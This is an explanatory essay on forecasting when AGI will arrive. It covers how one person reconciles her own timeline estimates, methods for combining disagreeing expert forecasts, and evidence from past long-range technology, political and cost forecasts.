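It helps to ask both ways, once with fixed years and once with fixed probabilities. Maria answers the fixed-year questions first, because they don't suggest that AGI must arrive. She gives 10% by 2036, 30% by 2046 and 50% by 2066. A few days later, without looking at those answers, she names the years by which AGI is 10%, 50% and 90% likely. She says 2031, 2046 and 2076.

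The two sets can't both be right. Her probability for 2046 is 30% in one and 50% in the other. If she gives 10% by 2031 and 10% by 2036, she gives AGI no chance of arriving in the five years between, which she doesn't believe. The second set also implies roughly 80% by 2066, while the first has 50%.

**Fill all the bins.** Maria now sets both lists aside and fills in six bins.

| Arrival of AGI | First attempt | After testing the ends |
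|---|---|---|
| By October 2031 | 8% | 12% |
| 2031 to 2046 | 30% | 26% |
| 2046 to 2076 | 27% | 27% |
| 2076 to 2126 | 15% | 20% |
| After 2126 | 12% | 7% |
| Never | 8% | 8% |

**Reconcile.** She compares the first attempt with her earlier answers and writes down a reason for each large difference. Her bins give 65% by 2076, but she had earlier named 2076 as the date by which AGI was 90% likely. She realises that she was then picturing how AGI would come about, and had left no room for a permanent ban or a problem that takes two centuries to solve, so she keeps the 65%. For 2046 the bins give 38%, between her earlier answers of 30% and 50%. She remembers that 30% had felt safe and that 50% came from extending recent trends without allowing for a stall, so she keeps the 38%. If she had found no reason to prefer either earlier answer, she could have given them equal weight, as ESPAI does,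 and written 40%.

She also rechecks her original 80% band, 2031 to 2076. In her bins, the probability of an arrival between those dates is only 57%. Like the people in the experiments, she had produced a band that she would not have accepted from someone else.

An equivalent bet tests the ends of a forecast by comparing an uncertain event with a lottery whose odds are known. Maria imagines one ticket that pays $100 if AGI arrives by October 2031, and another that pays $100 if she draws a red ball from a bag of 100 balls, 8 of them red. She prefers the AGI ticket, so 8% is too low. She increases the number of red balls in the 100 until she has no preference, at 12. She then raises the first bin to 12% and takes the four points from the second, since she is still happy with 38% by 2046.

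She tests the far end the same way, with a ticket that pays if AGI has not arrived by October 2126. Her bins give this 20%, but she prefers a bag with 20 red balls, and keeps preferring it until it has only 15. So she moves five points from "after 2126" to the bin before it.

When comparing these bets, Maria should imagine that someone who already knows what happens will settle both tickets today. Otherwise, she might prefer one ticket for reasons unrelated to probability, such as that she won't be alive in 2126 or that money could be worth much more or much less to her in a world with AGI.

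Maria's final probabilities are 12% by 2031, 38% by 2046, 65% by 2076 and 85% by 2126. The median is around 2060. The 80% band runs from about the end of 2030 to some time after 2126, more than twice as wide as her first one. Nobody knows yet whether the procedure makes 50-year forecasts more accurate, because none has reached its target date. Maria should keep her first two sets of answers, since the gap between 30% and 50% is a fair indication of how firmly she holds the 38%.

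## Combining forecasts that disagree

Maria could settle her conflicting answers by asking herself why she had given them. Someone with conflicting forecasts from other people usually can't ask them for their reasons and has to combine the numbers as they stand. The common methods can give quite different results from the same forecasts.

### From many answers to one curve

The ESPAI organisers combine many researchers' answers into a single timeline distribution. In December 2024, Adamczewski reanalysed the 2023 data to see how much the result depends on the method of combining them.

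Each respondent gave three points, at years or probabilities that depended on which version of the question they saw, so the analyst has to draw a full curve for each person before combining the forecasts.

The organisers fitted a gamma distribution, a curve with two adjustable parameters, to each respondent's three points. Such a curve can match any two of the points but usually not all three. They picked the curve with the smallest squared error, which counts a miss from 99% to 94% the same as one from 50% to 45%. As a result, some curves fit two points closely and miss the third badly. One respondent gave a 90% chance within 150 years, but the fitted curve gave 99.98%, which raises the odds several hundredfold. Adamczewski replaced the gamma curves with flexible ones that pass through all three points. The combined forecast hardly changed, probably because most of the original fits were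 acceptable, though he does not fully understand why the effect was so small.

The next step, combining the curves, matters much more. The organisers take the mean of everyone's probabilities for each year, while Adamczewski takes the median. For early years the median is lower than the mean, because most people give low probabilities and a minority give high ones. For late years the median is higher, because most people are nearly certain and a minority still give much lower probabilities. The median therefore gives a narrower distribution. He rates the effect of this change as high and his confidence that it is an improvement as "very low".

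His caution seems right, because a median can badly misrepresent a divided group. For FAOL by 2080 or 2100, the respondents' forecasts cluster near 0% and near 100%. Suppose 51 people say 0% and 49 say 100%. The median is 0% and the mean is 49%. If two people switch from 0% to 100%, the median jumps to 100%, while the mean rises only to 51%.

Adamczewski also merged the HLMI and FAOL answers with equal weight, since the two definitions describe nearly the same event. Of 20 articles he had checked that cited the survey, seven reported at least one of the two dates, and six of those gave only the earlier HLMI date. In the original analysis, the HLMI curve reaches 20% in 2031 and 80% in 2110, and the FAOL curve reaches 20% in 2051 and 80% in 2843. His merged curve reaches 20% in 2048 and 80% in 2103. Its 80% date is earlier than in either original curve, which must be mainly because he used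 the median, since a mean of the two curves would lie between them.

The change he is most confident about is showing how widely the individual curves differ, which would leave the combined curve as it is. The combined curve gives a 20% chance of automation by 2048, but the middle half of respondents range from 1% to 60%. By 2103 the middle half range from 25% to 100%. A band containing 95% of the individual curves would cover almost the entire chart. A reader who sees only "20% by 2048" could easily think that most researchers roughly agree with that figure, when many think automation by then is either nearly impossible or more likely than not.

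Showing the spread also exposes some doubtful answers. A commenter on Grilo (2025), *Experts' AI timelines are longer than you have been told?*, pointed out that at least a quarter of the experts seem certain of full automation by 2103, and doubted that they were really experts. Grilo agreed that they were overconfident. This may be a little unfair, because the survey didn't ask about 2103, and some of the 100% figures come from extending a fitted curve. However, many respondents did enter 0% or 100% for the years they were asked about.

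### Averaging probabilities, dates or odds

A linear pool averages the forecasters' probabilities for each date, as the ESPAI organisers do. Quantile averaging instead averages the dates at which the forecasters reach each probability. If one forecaster reaches 50% in 2035 and another in 2055, the quantile average reaches 50% in 2045.

The geometric mean of odds is a third method. It turns each probability *p* into odds, *p*/(1 − *p*), multiplies the odds of all *n* forecasters, takes the *n*th root and turns the result back into a probability. If three forecasters give 55%, 21% and 5%, the combined odds are

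(55/45 × 21/79 × 5/95)^(1/3) = 0.258,

which is a probability of 0.258/1.258, or about 20%.

The table applies the methods to three forecasters. The middle one has Ord's figures from the earlier comparison, and the other two are invented. The quantile averages are rough because they require dates the forecasters did not state, which were interpolated or extrapolated in the same way as Ord's figures.

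| | By 2031 | By 2046 | By 2076 | By 2126 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early forecaster | 55% | 88% | 95% | 98% |
| Middle forecaster | 21% | 62% | 81% | 90% |
| Late forecaster | 5% | 40% | 70% | 85% |
| **Linear pool** | **27%** | **63%** | **82%** | **91%** |
| Geometric mean of odds | 20% | 67% | 85% | 93% |
| Quantile average | about 16% | about 60% | about 82% | about 91% |

The median at each date is the middle forecaster's row, and it would not change if the early forecaster raised 55% to 99%. Adamczewski likes the median because it gives the same curve whether taken over probabilities or over years. He suspected this was a theorem but had not found a proof. *Median Aggregation of Distribution Functions* had already shown that the two methods are equivalent under certain conditions.

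The choice of method matters most for 2031, where the results range from 16% to 27%. For 2126 they differ by only two points. The linear pool's 27% for 2031 depends heavily on the early forecaster, whose 55% makes up most of the three forecasts' total of 81 points. Anyone who publishes the 27% should include the three original figures.

### Why the linear pool stays wide

*Flexible Model Aggregation for Quantile Regression* (2021) shows the difference between averaging probabilities and averaging quantiles with two bell curves that barely overlap. In an AGI version of this example, one forecaster expects AGI in 2036, with a standard deviation of 2.5 years, and the other in 2056, with a standard deviation of 5 years. Averaging their probabilities, known as linear pooling, produces a hump around each date and an 80% band from 2034 to 2060. Averaging their quantiles produces a single hump centred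 on 2046, with an 80% band from 2041 to 2051. The combined probability of AGI in that decade is then 80%, although the first forecaster puts it at only about 2% and the second at about 15%.

The linear pool treats each forecaster as possibly right, so the gap between their mean dates adds to the pool's variance, as in the earlier split between uncertainty and disagreement. Quantile averaging averages the forecasts' centres and widths separately, so the gap between 2036 and 2056 does not widen the combined forecast.

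Lichtendahl and colleagues (2013), in *Is It Better to Average Probabilities or Quantiles?*, proved that averaging quantiles always gives the same mean as averaging probabilities, but a lower variance. In their tests on forecasts of US inflation and economic growth from the Survey of Professional Forecasters, the average of quantiles did better whether the average of probabilities was overconfident or underconfident.

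Cooke (2022), in *Averaging quantiles, variance shrinkage, and overconfidence*, found nearly the opposite in data from 49 studies of expert judgement. He tested whether the experts' combined ranges contained the true values about as often as they should. Quantile averages failed this test at the 5% level in 28 studies, while equally weighted linear pools failed in two.

Each result could be right for its own kind of question. Economists forecasting next year's inflation share good data and a long record of similar years, and much of their disagreement may therefore be noise worth averaging away. AGI forecasters have no such record and often disagree about how AI progress works, so Cooke's warning about false precision seems more relevant to them. *Angular Combining of Forecasts of Probability Distributions* (2023) proposes a compromise between the two methods and recommends testing which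 does better in each application, but nobody can run that test for AGI dates.

Linear pooling has its own known fault, which is underconfidence. *A Kernel Score Perspective on Forecast Disagreement and the Linear Pool* (Krüger, 2024) proves, for a broad family of scoring rules, that if each forecast's stated uncertainty matches its actual errors, the pooled forecast is underconfident, and more so the more the forecasts disagree. This happens because forecasters often know different things. Suppose two people start at 50%, look at independent evidence and each arrive at 80%, or odds of 4 to 1. Someone who had seen both sets of evidence would multiply the odds to get 16 to 1, or 94%. The linear pool and the geometric mean of odds both give 80%.

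This fault probably matters less for AGI. Timeline forecasters mostly look at the same benchmarks, models and surveys, so combining their forecasts adds less new evidence than in the example. Their individual bands are also probably too narrow. *Forecast combinations* (2022), a review of the field, explains that pooling overconfident forecasts can improve calibration because it widens the bands. It also warns that the pool can still be overconfident if the forecasters are overconfident in the same direction.

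Krüger also shows exactly how much pooling helps. If AGI arrives in time, the three forecasts for 2031 have an average squared error of 0.576, and the pool's is 0.533. If it doesn't, the average is 0.116 and the pool's is 0.073. Either way, the pool's error is lower by 0.043, the variance of the three probabilities. The pool may still do worse than the best forecaster, but nobody knows yet who that is.

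In the three-forecaster table, quantile averaging changes the early dates far more than the late ones. It delays the 10% date from a little under two years to nearly four, but leaves the chance of AGI by 2126 almost unchanged. This happens because timeline distributions have long right-hand tails, and the latest date dominates an average. The problem is worse when a forecaster gives some probability to "never". If the late forecaster gives it 12%, they have no date for 90%, and neither does the average. Similarly, Adamczewski could not average the years in the ESPAI answers because a few enormous numbers would have pushed every date into the remote future.

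### When to average odds

The geometric mean of odds gives the same combined forecast whether one applies shared evidence before or after combining. Suppose a new result doubles everyone's odds of AGI by 2031, which moves the three forecasters to 71%, 35% and 10%. The geometric mean moves from 20% to 34% in either order. The linear pool gives 38% if one updates the forecasts first and 43% if one combines them first. To make these two figures agree, one would also have to give more weight to the forecasters who had expected the new result.

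But the geometric mean of odds is very sensitive to extreme answers. Adamczewski compares two pairs of forecasts, 1% with 10%, and 0.1% with 10%. The linear pool barely changes, from 5.5% to about 5.1%, whereas the geometric mean of odds falls from 3.2% to 1.0%. The larger drop is reasonable if the person saying 0.1% has strong evidence, but not if they are overconfident. A single forecast of exactly 0% makes the combined forecast 0%, unless someone else says 100%, in which case the result is undefined. So many ESPAI curves were practically at 0% or 100% that he couldn't use the method without first replacing the extreme values. The choice of replacement values is subjective and strongly affects the result.

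*Average probabilities, not log odds* gives the example of someone who has heard 1% from one expert and 10% from another and doesn't know which to trust. If exactly one expert is right and each is equally likely to be, the probability is 0.5 × 1% + 0.5 × 10%, or 5.5%, which is the linear pool. The geometric mean of odds makes more sense when both experts have weighed the evidence carefully and neither is likely to be badly wrong.

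AGI forecasters are closer to the first situation. They disagree about whether AI will greatly speed up its own development and whether current methods are enough to reach AGI, and one side is probably much nearer the truth on each question. The linear pool is therefore the better default for AGI dates, and the geometric mean can be reported beside it as a check.

### Does disagreement oblige everyone to be unsure?

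Ord argues in his Forethought essay that people should respond to lasting disagreement among experts by holding a broad distribution. Someone with a narrow distribution has to believe that equally able and informed people who disagree are very unlikely to be seeing things more clearly, even though between two equals that happens about half the time. The experts also come from different fields, and no single person is well placed to judge all their evidence. Ord suggests that a mixture of the 2023 forecasts by Kokotajlo, Cotra and Erdil, which would be a linear pool, is a reasonable choice.

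Disagreement can widen a forecast even when the forecaster gives a colleague's view less than equal weight. Suppose a forecaster is sure that AGI will arrive by 2035 but admits some chance that a colleague with a median of 2045 has the better view. Half of the weight given to the colleague's view falls after 2045. If that weight exceeds 20%, more than 10% of the forecaster's probability lies beyond 2045, so an 80% band with 10% in each tail can't end before then. To keep a band that ends before 2045, the forecaster would have to be at least 80% sure that their own view is the better one.

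80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* similarly argues that nobody should board an aeroplane if 30% of experts say it will explode and 70% say it won't. If every expert is certain, the linear pool gives a 30% chance of an explosion.

However, the width of the disagreement depends on who is asked. Removing the late forecaster from the example raises the pooled forecast for 2031 from 27% to 38%, and removing the early one instead lowers it to 13%. When the Forecasting Research Institute asked when AI would complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% success, the median answer was 2028 among superforecasters, 2030 among experts and 2037 among the public. Ord presents Amodei and Erdil as examples of short and long timelines, so it is unsurprising that their forecasts are far apart. Selection can't be the whole explanation, though, because the ESPAI organisers did not choose respondents for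 their views on timelines and still found very wide disagreement, even if question wording accounts for part of it.

Some of the people who disagree may also not be peers. 80,000 Hours points out that researchers can publish AI papers by specialising in one type of algorithm, which doesn't make them well calibrated or good at judging trends across the field. This is a fair reason to give some answers less weight, but it is hard to apply to AGI dates because nobody has a track record of predicting them. Without one, it is easy to count only the people who agree with you as experts. Equal weights are a sensible starting point. Krüger shows that they are optimal if all the forecasters are expected to do equally well and every pair is expected to disagree by the same amount. In Cooke's studies, weighting experts by their past performance failed the accuracy test three times, while equal weights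 failed it twice.

Ord's argument is a good one against narrow forecasts, but it does not determine how broad a forecast should be. Someone who has studied the question closely can reasonably give more weight to their own view than to anyone else's, but they would need unusually strong evidence to give other views almost none. Ord also favors a broad distribution because many of the experts are individually very unsure, and this reason holds even for a reader who trusts only one of them.

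### Counting the same opinion twice

A hundred forecasts provide much less evidence than they seem to if most of them repeat the views of the same few people. *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you're deferring to* suggests that only a small fraction of those who report a timeline may have worked one out, and that everyone's knowledge may come from the same ten or so people. Repetition then makes a date seem better supported than it is. Groups whose members mostly talk to each other can also converge on a date without good reason.

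There is little data on how often people defer to others on AGI timelines. Clarke (2023, *Deference on AI timelines*) asked readers of two online forums whom they deferred to most, and 91 responded in October 2022. The most common answer was themselves. The respondents were volunteers, and people may not notice how much a well-known forecast has influenced their own view.

The three forecasters' figures for 2031 show how deference can distort a pool.

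| | Own views | Everyone moves halfway to the average | The other two move halfway to the early forecaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early forecaster | 55% | 41% | 55% |
| Middle forecaster | 21% | 24% | 38% |
| Late forecaster | 5% | 16% | 30% |
| **Linear pool** | **27%** | **27%** | **41%** |

When everyone moves towards the average, the pool stays at 27%, but the gap between the highest and lowest forecasts shrinks from 50 percentage points to 25. The forecasters would seem to be reaching a consensus, although none of them had learned anything new about AI. When the other two defer to the early forecaster, the pool rises to 41%, because that person's opinion now has two-thirds of the weight. Ord notes that since 2023 Kokotajlo's forecast has moved later and Erdil's earlier. This is evidence for a date in between only if they were responding to events and not to each other.

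Forecasters should give two figures. The first is their own view, based only on the evidence and arguments they have examined themselves, and the second also takes other people's forecasts into account. For example, a forecaster who expects AGI later than two others do might write "5% by 2031 on my own reading of the evidence, and 16% after giving weight to the other two". A pool of the three forecasts should use the 5%, because the 16% would count the other two forecasters' opinions again. The forecaster should use the 16% when deciding how to act.

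Few people can fully separate their own judgment from other people's forecasts, since most have read some before making their own. It still helps if they name their main influences. "I just defer to Cotra" is a respectable answer, and whoever combines the forecasts then knows to count Cotra's once and leave this one out.

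## How well past long-range technology forecasts did

People have long forecast technologies 20, 30 and 50 years ahead, and many of those forecasts can now be checked. Nobody has a track record of predicting AGI dates, so they are the nearest thing to a test of whether such long-range forecasting works. Most reviewers have only counted how many forecasts came true. A few researchers collected probabilities and scored them, which gives much more information about calibration but covers far fewer subjects.

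### One hundred forecasts for the year 2000

In 1967 Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener published *The Year 2000*, which listed 100 technical innovations they considered very likely by the end of the century. Richard Albright later asked eight experts from industry and universities to grade the list, and published the results in 2002. Muehlhauser reviewed those results for Open Philanthropy in *Evaluation of some technology forecasts from "The Year 2000"* (2016).

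Each expert rated each forecast from 1 to 5, where 1 meant a remarkable prediction that had come true, 2 a good one that had come true, 3 something that might still happen, 4 a plain miss and 5 an absurdity. Albright counted a forecast as accurate if its average rating was 2 or lower, and about 45% met that standard. The experts gave their best ratings to forecasts such as cheap high-capacity communication, widespread business use of computers and satellite broadcasts to homes. The worst-rated forecasts included human hibernation, mining with nuclear explosives and an inexpensive defence against ballistic missiles.

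The 45% depends partly on the averaging rule. If seven experts give a forecast a 2 and the eighth gives it a 3, it averages 2.125 and counts as a miss, although seven of the eight think it came true. A forecast counts as accurate if four experts give it a 1 and four give it a 3, because the average is exactly 2, although half think it hasn't happened. Muehlhauser guesses that a better rule would not change the overall picture much, but he did not have the individual ratings to check. The experts also differed greatly in how many forecasts they thought had come true, and disagreed most about vaguely worded ones, such as one about new techniques for keeping fit.

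Kahn and Wiener wrote that a responsible person could argue for "a great likelihood" of each of the 100 innovations on their list by 2000, and that they themselves would probably agree in 90–95% of cases. Muehlhauser takes this to mean that they expected 90–95 of the 100 to come true, which would make them hugely overconfident. His best evidence is a second list in the book, of 25 "less likely" innovations. Kahn and Wiener called these even-money bets, give or take a factor of five, which means odds between 1 to 5 and 5 to 1, or probabilities between 17% and 83%. Anything on the first list should therefore have had a probability above 83%.

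He also considers a milder reading, on which "a great likelihood" meant roughly 65–90%. Even at 65%, about 58 of the 90 forecasts should have come true, well above 45, so the forecasts were probably overconfident on either reading. Being right about nearly half of 100 innovations, up to 33 years ahead, could still be respectable, depending on how obvious the innovations looked in 1967. No poll of other experts from that time exists for comparison.

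### Seven obstacles

Muehlhauser then looked for other reviews of forecasts made at least ten years ahead. He found only a few, including Fye and colleagues (2013) on technology forecasts in general and Kott and Perconti (2018) on military technology. Fye and colleagues found that forecasts over shorter horizons were more accurate. Because they documented their method unusually well, Muehlhauser commissioned a follow-up on long-range forecasts alone, which Mullins completed in 2018. Muehlhauser found its results hard to learn from too, and he was not convinced by either study's estimate of how well random guesses would have done.

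In *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine*, Karnofsky gives overall accuracy rates of 76% and 37% for two of the studies that Muehlhauser found. He points out that these percentages are hard to interpret without knowing whether the higher one reflects better forecasters or easier forecasts.

In Muehlhauser (2019), *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, he gives seven reasons why these exercises teach so little.

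1. Many forecasts are too vague to grade. One from 1964 was that "reliable weather forecasts" would be in use between 1972 and 1988, with no indication of how accurate they had to be.
2. Even precise forecasts can be hard to check. One from 1967 put the US population aged 14 and over at about 232 million in 2000. Mullins found two sources for the true figure, but they disagreed substantially and one counted only people aged 15 and over.
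3. Forecasters rarely stated probabilities. Someone who gets half their forecasts right is well calibrated if they gave each one 50%, and badly overconfident if they gave each one 90%.
4. There is usually nothing to compare the forecasts with, such as a simple extension of the trend or a poll of educated people from the same year. A high score may only mean that the questions were easy.
5. Forecasters had little incentive to be accurate. As far as Muehlhauser could tell, nobody involved in even the best-known exercises ever went back to check the results.
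6. Very few studies can show why some forecasts did better than others, because the researchers did not assign forecasting methods at random.
7. Past exercises may be too unlike the forecasts that a reader cares about. Muehlhauser wanted to judge his colleagues' forecasts about grants. They wrote their questions quickly and often loosely, but many had trained in calibration, which few earlier forecasters had done.

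These are reasons to think the record is uninformative, not that it is bad. An AGI forecaster can avoid the first three problems by specifying the forecast exactly, naming the evidence in advance and stating probabilities. The fourth is harder to avoid because a single arrival date will reveal little about whether a forecast beat the base rate.

### Science-fiction writers and futurists

Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, wanted to assess people whose fame did not come from correct predictions. He chose Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein, often called the "Big Three" of mid-century science fiction, and asked the consultancy Arb Research to grade the predictions in their non-fiction.

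Arb spent about eight weeks on the work. It searched 475 files, covering about a third of the three men's non-fiction, for predictions. Graders marked each prediction as correct, incorrect or ambiguous and rated its difficulty from 1 (already generally known) to 5 (prescient, with no trend to go on). They also separated predictions about what technology could do from predictions about its effects on the economy or culture. Most predictions had no clear date, so Arb generally gave them the average horizon of the same author's dated ones. The table covers predictions made at least 30 years ahead and leaves out those marked ambiguous. "Harder" means a difficulty of 4 or 5.

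| | All predictions | What technology could do | Harder predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 23 of 52 correct (44%) | 11 of 15 (73%) | 10 of 21 (48%) |
| Clarke | 129 of 277 (47%) | 85 of 167 (51%) | 14 of 24 (58%) |
| Heinlein | 19 of 60 (32%) | 14 of 34 (41%) | 1 of 17 (6%) |

Karnofsky considers Asimov's record impressive, Clarke's solid and Heinlein's bad. In 1964 Asimov predicted that by 2014 only unmanned ships would have landed on Mars, and that people would read documents on the screens of their phones. But he also expected ground vehicles to travel a foot or two above the road. Some of Heinlein's correct predictions were close to worthless, such as his prediction that nobody would invent time travel.

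Karnofsky concludes that long-range forecasting by thoughtful people is mediocre but far from hopeless. He thinks recent forecasts of advanced AI should do at least as well as the three writers did, because they rest on surveys, long reports and explicit probabilities, while the writers were mostly guessing off the cuff. He had already argued publicly that advanced AI could make this the most important century in history, so he had some interest in a favourable result. But he chose the writers before seeing their scores, linked to the full data and admitted that others might judge the record differently.

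The hit rate depends heavily on how the ambiguous predictions are counted. The three writers together made 171 correct predictions, 218 incorrect and 69 ambiguous. Their combined hit rate is 44% if the ambiguous ones are excluded, 37% if they all count as misses and 52% if they all count as hits. For Asimov's predictions about technology itself, the rate ranges from 48% to 83%, depending on the same choice.

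All three writers did better on what technology could do than on how people would use it. Their combined figures are 51% for technology and 35% for its economic and cultural effects. The two groups may not have been equally difficult to predict, but the gap suggests more caution about milestones that depend on adoption, like Ord's doubling of scientific progress, than about those that depend only on what machines can do.

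The engineer Dan Luu judged futurists' record much more harshly than Karnofsky and Arb did. He took Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists and graded those whose predictions were old enough and clear enough to check. He put the hit rate at 10% for the business speaker Patrick Dixon, 7% for the inventor Ray Kurzweil and 3% for the physicist Michio Kaku. According to Linch's (2022) summary, Luu found the record of futurists "overall quite bad". Luu also sees this record as a reason to doubt today's long-range forecasts, which he thinks use similar methods.

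Kurzweil's accuracy score depends heavily on the grading. The entrepreneur Peter Diamandis credited him with 86% accuracy, counting 115 of 147 predictions as correct and another 12 as "essentially correct". Luu graded the list Diamandis had cited and got 7%. Karnofsky cites two other assessments, of predictions Kurzweil made in 1999. The predictions for 2009 were true about as often as false, while for 2019 the false ones outnumbered the true ones by almost three to one. This comparison is more useful than the overall percentages because Kurzweil made both sets of predictions in the same year and did much worse at 20 years than at 10.

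Luu also graded some people he remembered as good predictors. The programmer Steve Yegge made nine gradable predictions in 2004, mostly about the following five to ten years. Luu gave him 4.5 out of 9 for the predictions taken literally, and said that a grader who gave credit for being roughly right would give him seven or eight. The economist Bryan Caplan had won all 23 of his settled bets, usually by betting against other people's extreme claims. His perfect record shows good judgement about which claims to doubt, but it is little evidence of whether he could foresee a large change.

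Luu thinks the poor predictors extended exponential trends without understanding what drove them and seldom examined their past mistakes, while the good ones knew their subjects in detail and criticised their own errors. This advice is sensible, but the hit rates make the evidence for it look stronger than it is, because he picked the good predictors from memory and could easily have remembered people who fitted his explanation.

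Karnofsky and Luu disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Karnofsky mainly asks whether people can make interesting predictions that come true reasonably often. Luu graded futurists who predicted sweeping changes, often by a fixed date, and found that most of the changes had not arrived. Both could be right, because forecasters may often foresee which technologies are coming but be much too confident about how many will arrive and how soon. Errors in timing matter more to someone forecasting a date.

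### Probabilities checked after 25 years

The best test of stated probabilities at long range comes from world politics. In *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics*, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024) returned to questions that Tetlock had asked in 1988 and 1997 as a small addition to a larger study of expert judgement. Thirteen people answered in 1988 and 34 in 1997. In each of those years, participants gave the probability that each of 21 countries or groups would declare itself a nuclear power and back the claim with a test explosion within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 participants also answered 40 questions about secession and border changes in places such as Canada, Sudan and Ukraine. The last forecasts came due in 2022.

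The researchers used the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 90% scores 0.01 if the event happens and 0.81 if it doesn't, while a forecast of 50% scores 0.25 either way.

The study compared forecasters with a benchmark that assigned each question a probability equal to how often such events actually happened over that period. If 12% of the countries became nuclear powers within 25 years, the benchmark was 12% for each country. The comparison is demanding because nobody could have known these frequencies in advance.

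| Subject and horizon | Share that happened | Benchmark score | Generalists | Specialists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons, 5 years | 2% | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Nuclear weapons, 10 years | 10% | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| Nuclear weapons, 25 years | 12% | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Borders, 5 years | 10% | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Borders, 10 years | 13% | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Borders, 25 years | 23% | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

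The scores worsen with the horizon partly because more events happen in 25 years than in 5, which makes the questions harder. Comparing the scores with the benchmark allows for this. On nuclear weapons, the specialists beat the benchmark by two-thirds at 10 years and by half at 25. On borders, both groups beat it by about a third at 5 and 10 years, but only by about a tenth at 25.

Specialists were clearly better than generalists at forecasting the spread of nuclear weapons. They gave an average probability of 72% to the countries that declared themselves nuclear powers within 25 years, while generalists gave 52%. When specialists gave a probability above 50%, the event failed to happen 23% of the time, compared with 45% for generalists. One forecaster wrote in 1997 that India and Pakistan were close to declaring themselves nuclear powers and that North Korea was 5 to 10 years away. India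 and Pakistan tested weapons in 1998 and North Korea in 2006.

Specialists did no better than generalists at forecasting border changes. They gave an average probability of 37% to the changes that happened within 25 years, while generalists gave 41%. Tetlock and colleagues suggest that building a bomb depends on well-understood engineering, whereas political science has fewer reliable principles for predicting when a border will move. AGI might resemble either case, because it needs chips, electricity and money, which specialists can track, but may also need discoveries that nobody can schedule.

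The result for nuclear weapons depends on only three countries. Pakistan and North Korea each counted twice because they appeared in both years' questions, and India counted once, which gives five events among 42 cases. The researchers relied on people's own descriptions of their work to classify them as specialists, and the forecasters spent about a minute on each country. The answer scale had steps of 10 percentage points, so people who thought the chance was 3% had to choose between 0% and 10%. About 65% of all answers were zero.

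The researchers also chose slow-changing subjects to give forecasters a fair chance, and they concede that sceptics can object that the questions were easy and came from a calm period of history. So the study shows that people can make useful 25-year forecasts on some subjects, but it can't show how common those subjects are or whether AGI is one of them.

Tetlock and colleagues also checked whether people's answers for different horizons were consistent. If an event has the same chance of happening every year, a 20% probability over 5 years implies 36% over 10 and 67% over 25. People who gave at least 10% for the first five years mostly raised their later answers by less than this. They may have stayed too close to their first number, but a forecaster who is unsure of the yearly chance should also raise later answers more slowly. The base-rate formula given earlier for AGI, which allows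 for that uncertainty, turns 20% over 5 years into 33% over 10 and 56% over 25. An AGI forecaster who gives 20% over 5 years but much less than 56% over 25 needs a further reason, such as a high probability that AGI never arrives.

Averaging the forecasters' answers helped most at 25 years, where a simple average did slightly better than a more elaborate method designed to combine different people's information. The elaborate method did better at 5 and 10 years. The researchers tentatively suggest that specialised knowledge still matters over 10 years, but that most of the disagreement about 25 years is random error, which averaging removes.

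### How errors grow in cost forecasts

Forecasts of costs are easier to test than forecasts of political events because many technologies have decades of yearly prices. In *How predictable is technological progress?* (2016), J. Doyne Farmer and François Lafond used records for 66 technologies. They repeatedly took a date in the past, extended the cost trend using only the data available by then, and compared the result with what happened next. This let them measure many forecast errors at each horizon without waiting decades.

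They also derived how large the errors should be. In the simplest version of their model, the logarithm of a technology's cost changes each year by a fixed trend plus a random shock of typical size *K*. A forecast made *t* years ahead then goes wrong for two reasons. The shocks accumulate, which contributes *K*²*t* to the variance of the error. The forecaster also has to estimate the trend from *m* past years, so the estimate is off by about *K*/√*m* a year, and *t* years of that contribute *K*²*t*²/*m*. The typical error is therefore

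*K* √(*t* + *t*²/*m*).

At short horizons the first term dominates, and the error grows with the square root of time. Beyond *m* years the second term is larger, and the error grows almost in proportion to time. The table below illustrates the formula with 20 years of past data and a typical yearly shock of about 10%.

| Horizon | Typical error compared with 5 years | 80% band for the cost | Share of variance from misjudging the trend |
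|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 1 | forecast divided or multiplied by 1.4 | 20% |
| 20 years | 2.5 times | by 2.2 | 50% |
| 50 years | 5.3 times | by 5.4 | 71% |
| 100 years | 9.8 times | by 23 | 83% |

If the cost falls by about 10% a year and a 20-year cost forecast is off by a factor of 2.2, the technology will reach a target price roughly eight years earlier or later than predicted. Many measures of AI have less than seven years of past data, and even with seven, misjudging the trend becomes the larger source of error after seven years.

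Real errors are larger than this simple version implies, because one year's shock tends to carry over into the next. When Farmer and Lafond allowed for that, the errors for different technologies and horizons followed roughly the same distribution. This is good evidence that forecasters can use past errors to work out how wide a band should be. Their tests reached only about 20 years ahead, though, so the last two rows of the table apply the formula well beyond what they could check. The formula also assumes that the trend never changes, and over 50 or 100 years it probably would.

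Experts seem to make their forecast ranges too narrow. Jing Meng and colleagues (2021) took experts' cost forecasts for six energy technologies, and forecasts from simple models that extrapolated past costs, and compared both with the actual costs in 2019. The models' ranges contained the actual cost much more often than the experts' did, and the models' central forecasts were also closer. This fits the laboratory evidence on overprecision, which comes from tasks much less like technology forecasting, such as guessing the lengths of rivers.

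Almost all the forecasts, whether from experts or models, also underestimated how fast costs would fall, so combining them would not have removed the error. Meng and colleagues think the cause was probably government policies and market changes across the energy sector, which a model that only extends past costs can't anticipate. A band based on past errors is therefore a better starting point than an expert's first guess, but it can still be centred on the wrong value.

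### What each horizon has behind it

Evidence on the accuracy of forecasts is strongest at 5 and 10 years. Tetlock and colleagues scored stated probabilities on two subjects at those horizons, and cost extrapolations have been tested many more times at those horizons than at longer ones. Both kinds of evidence also exist at about 20 years, but the scored probabilities come from 47 people answering questions about politics. There is much less evidence on 20-year probabilities for the invention of a new technology, because most people who made such predictions didn't state probabilities.

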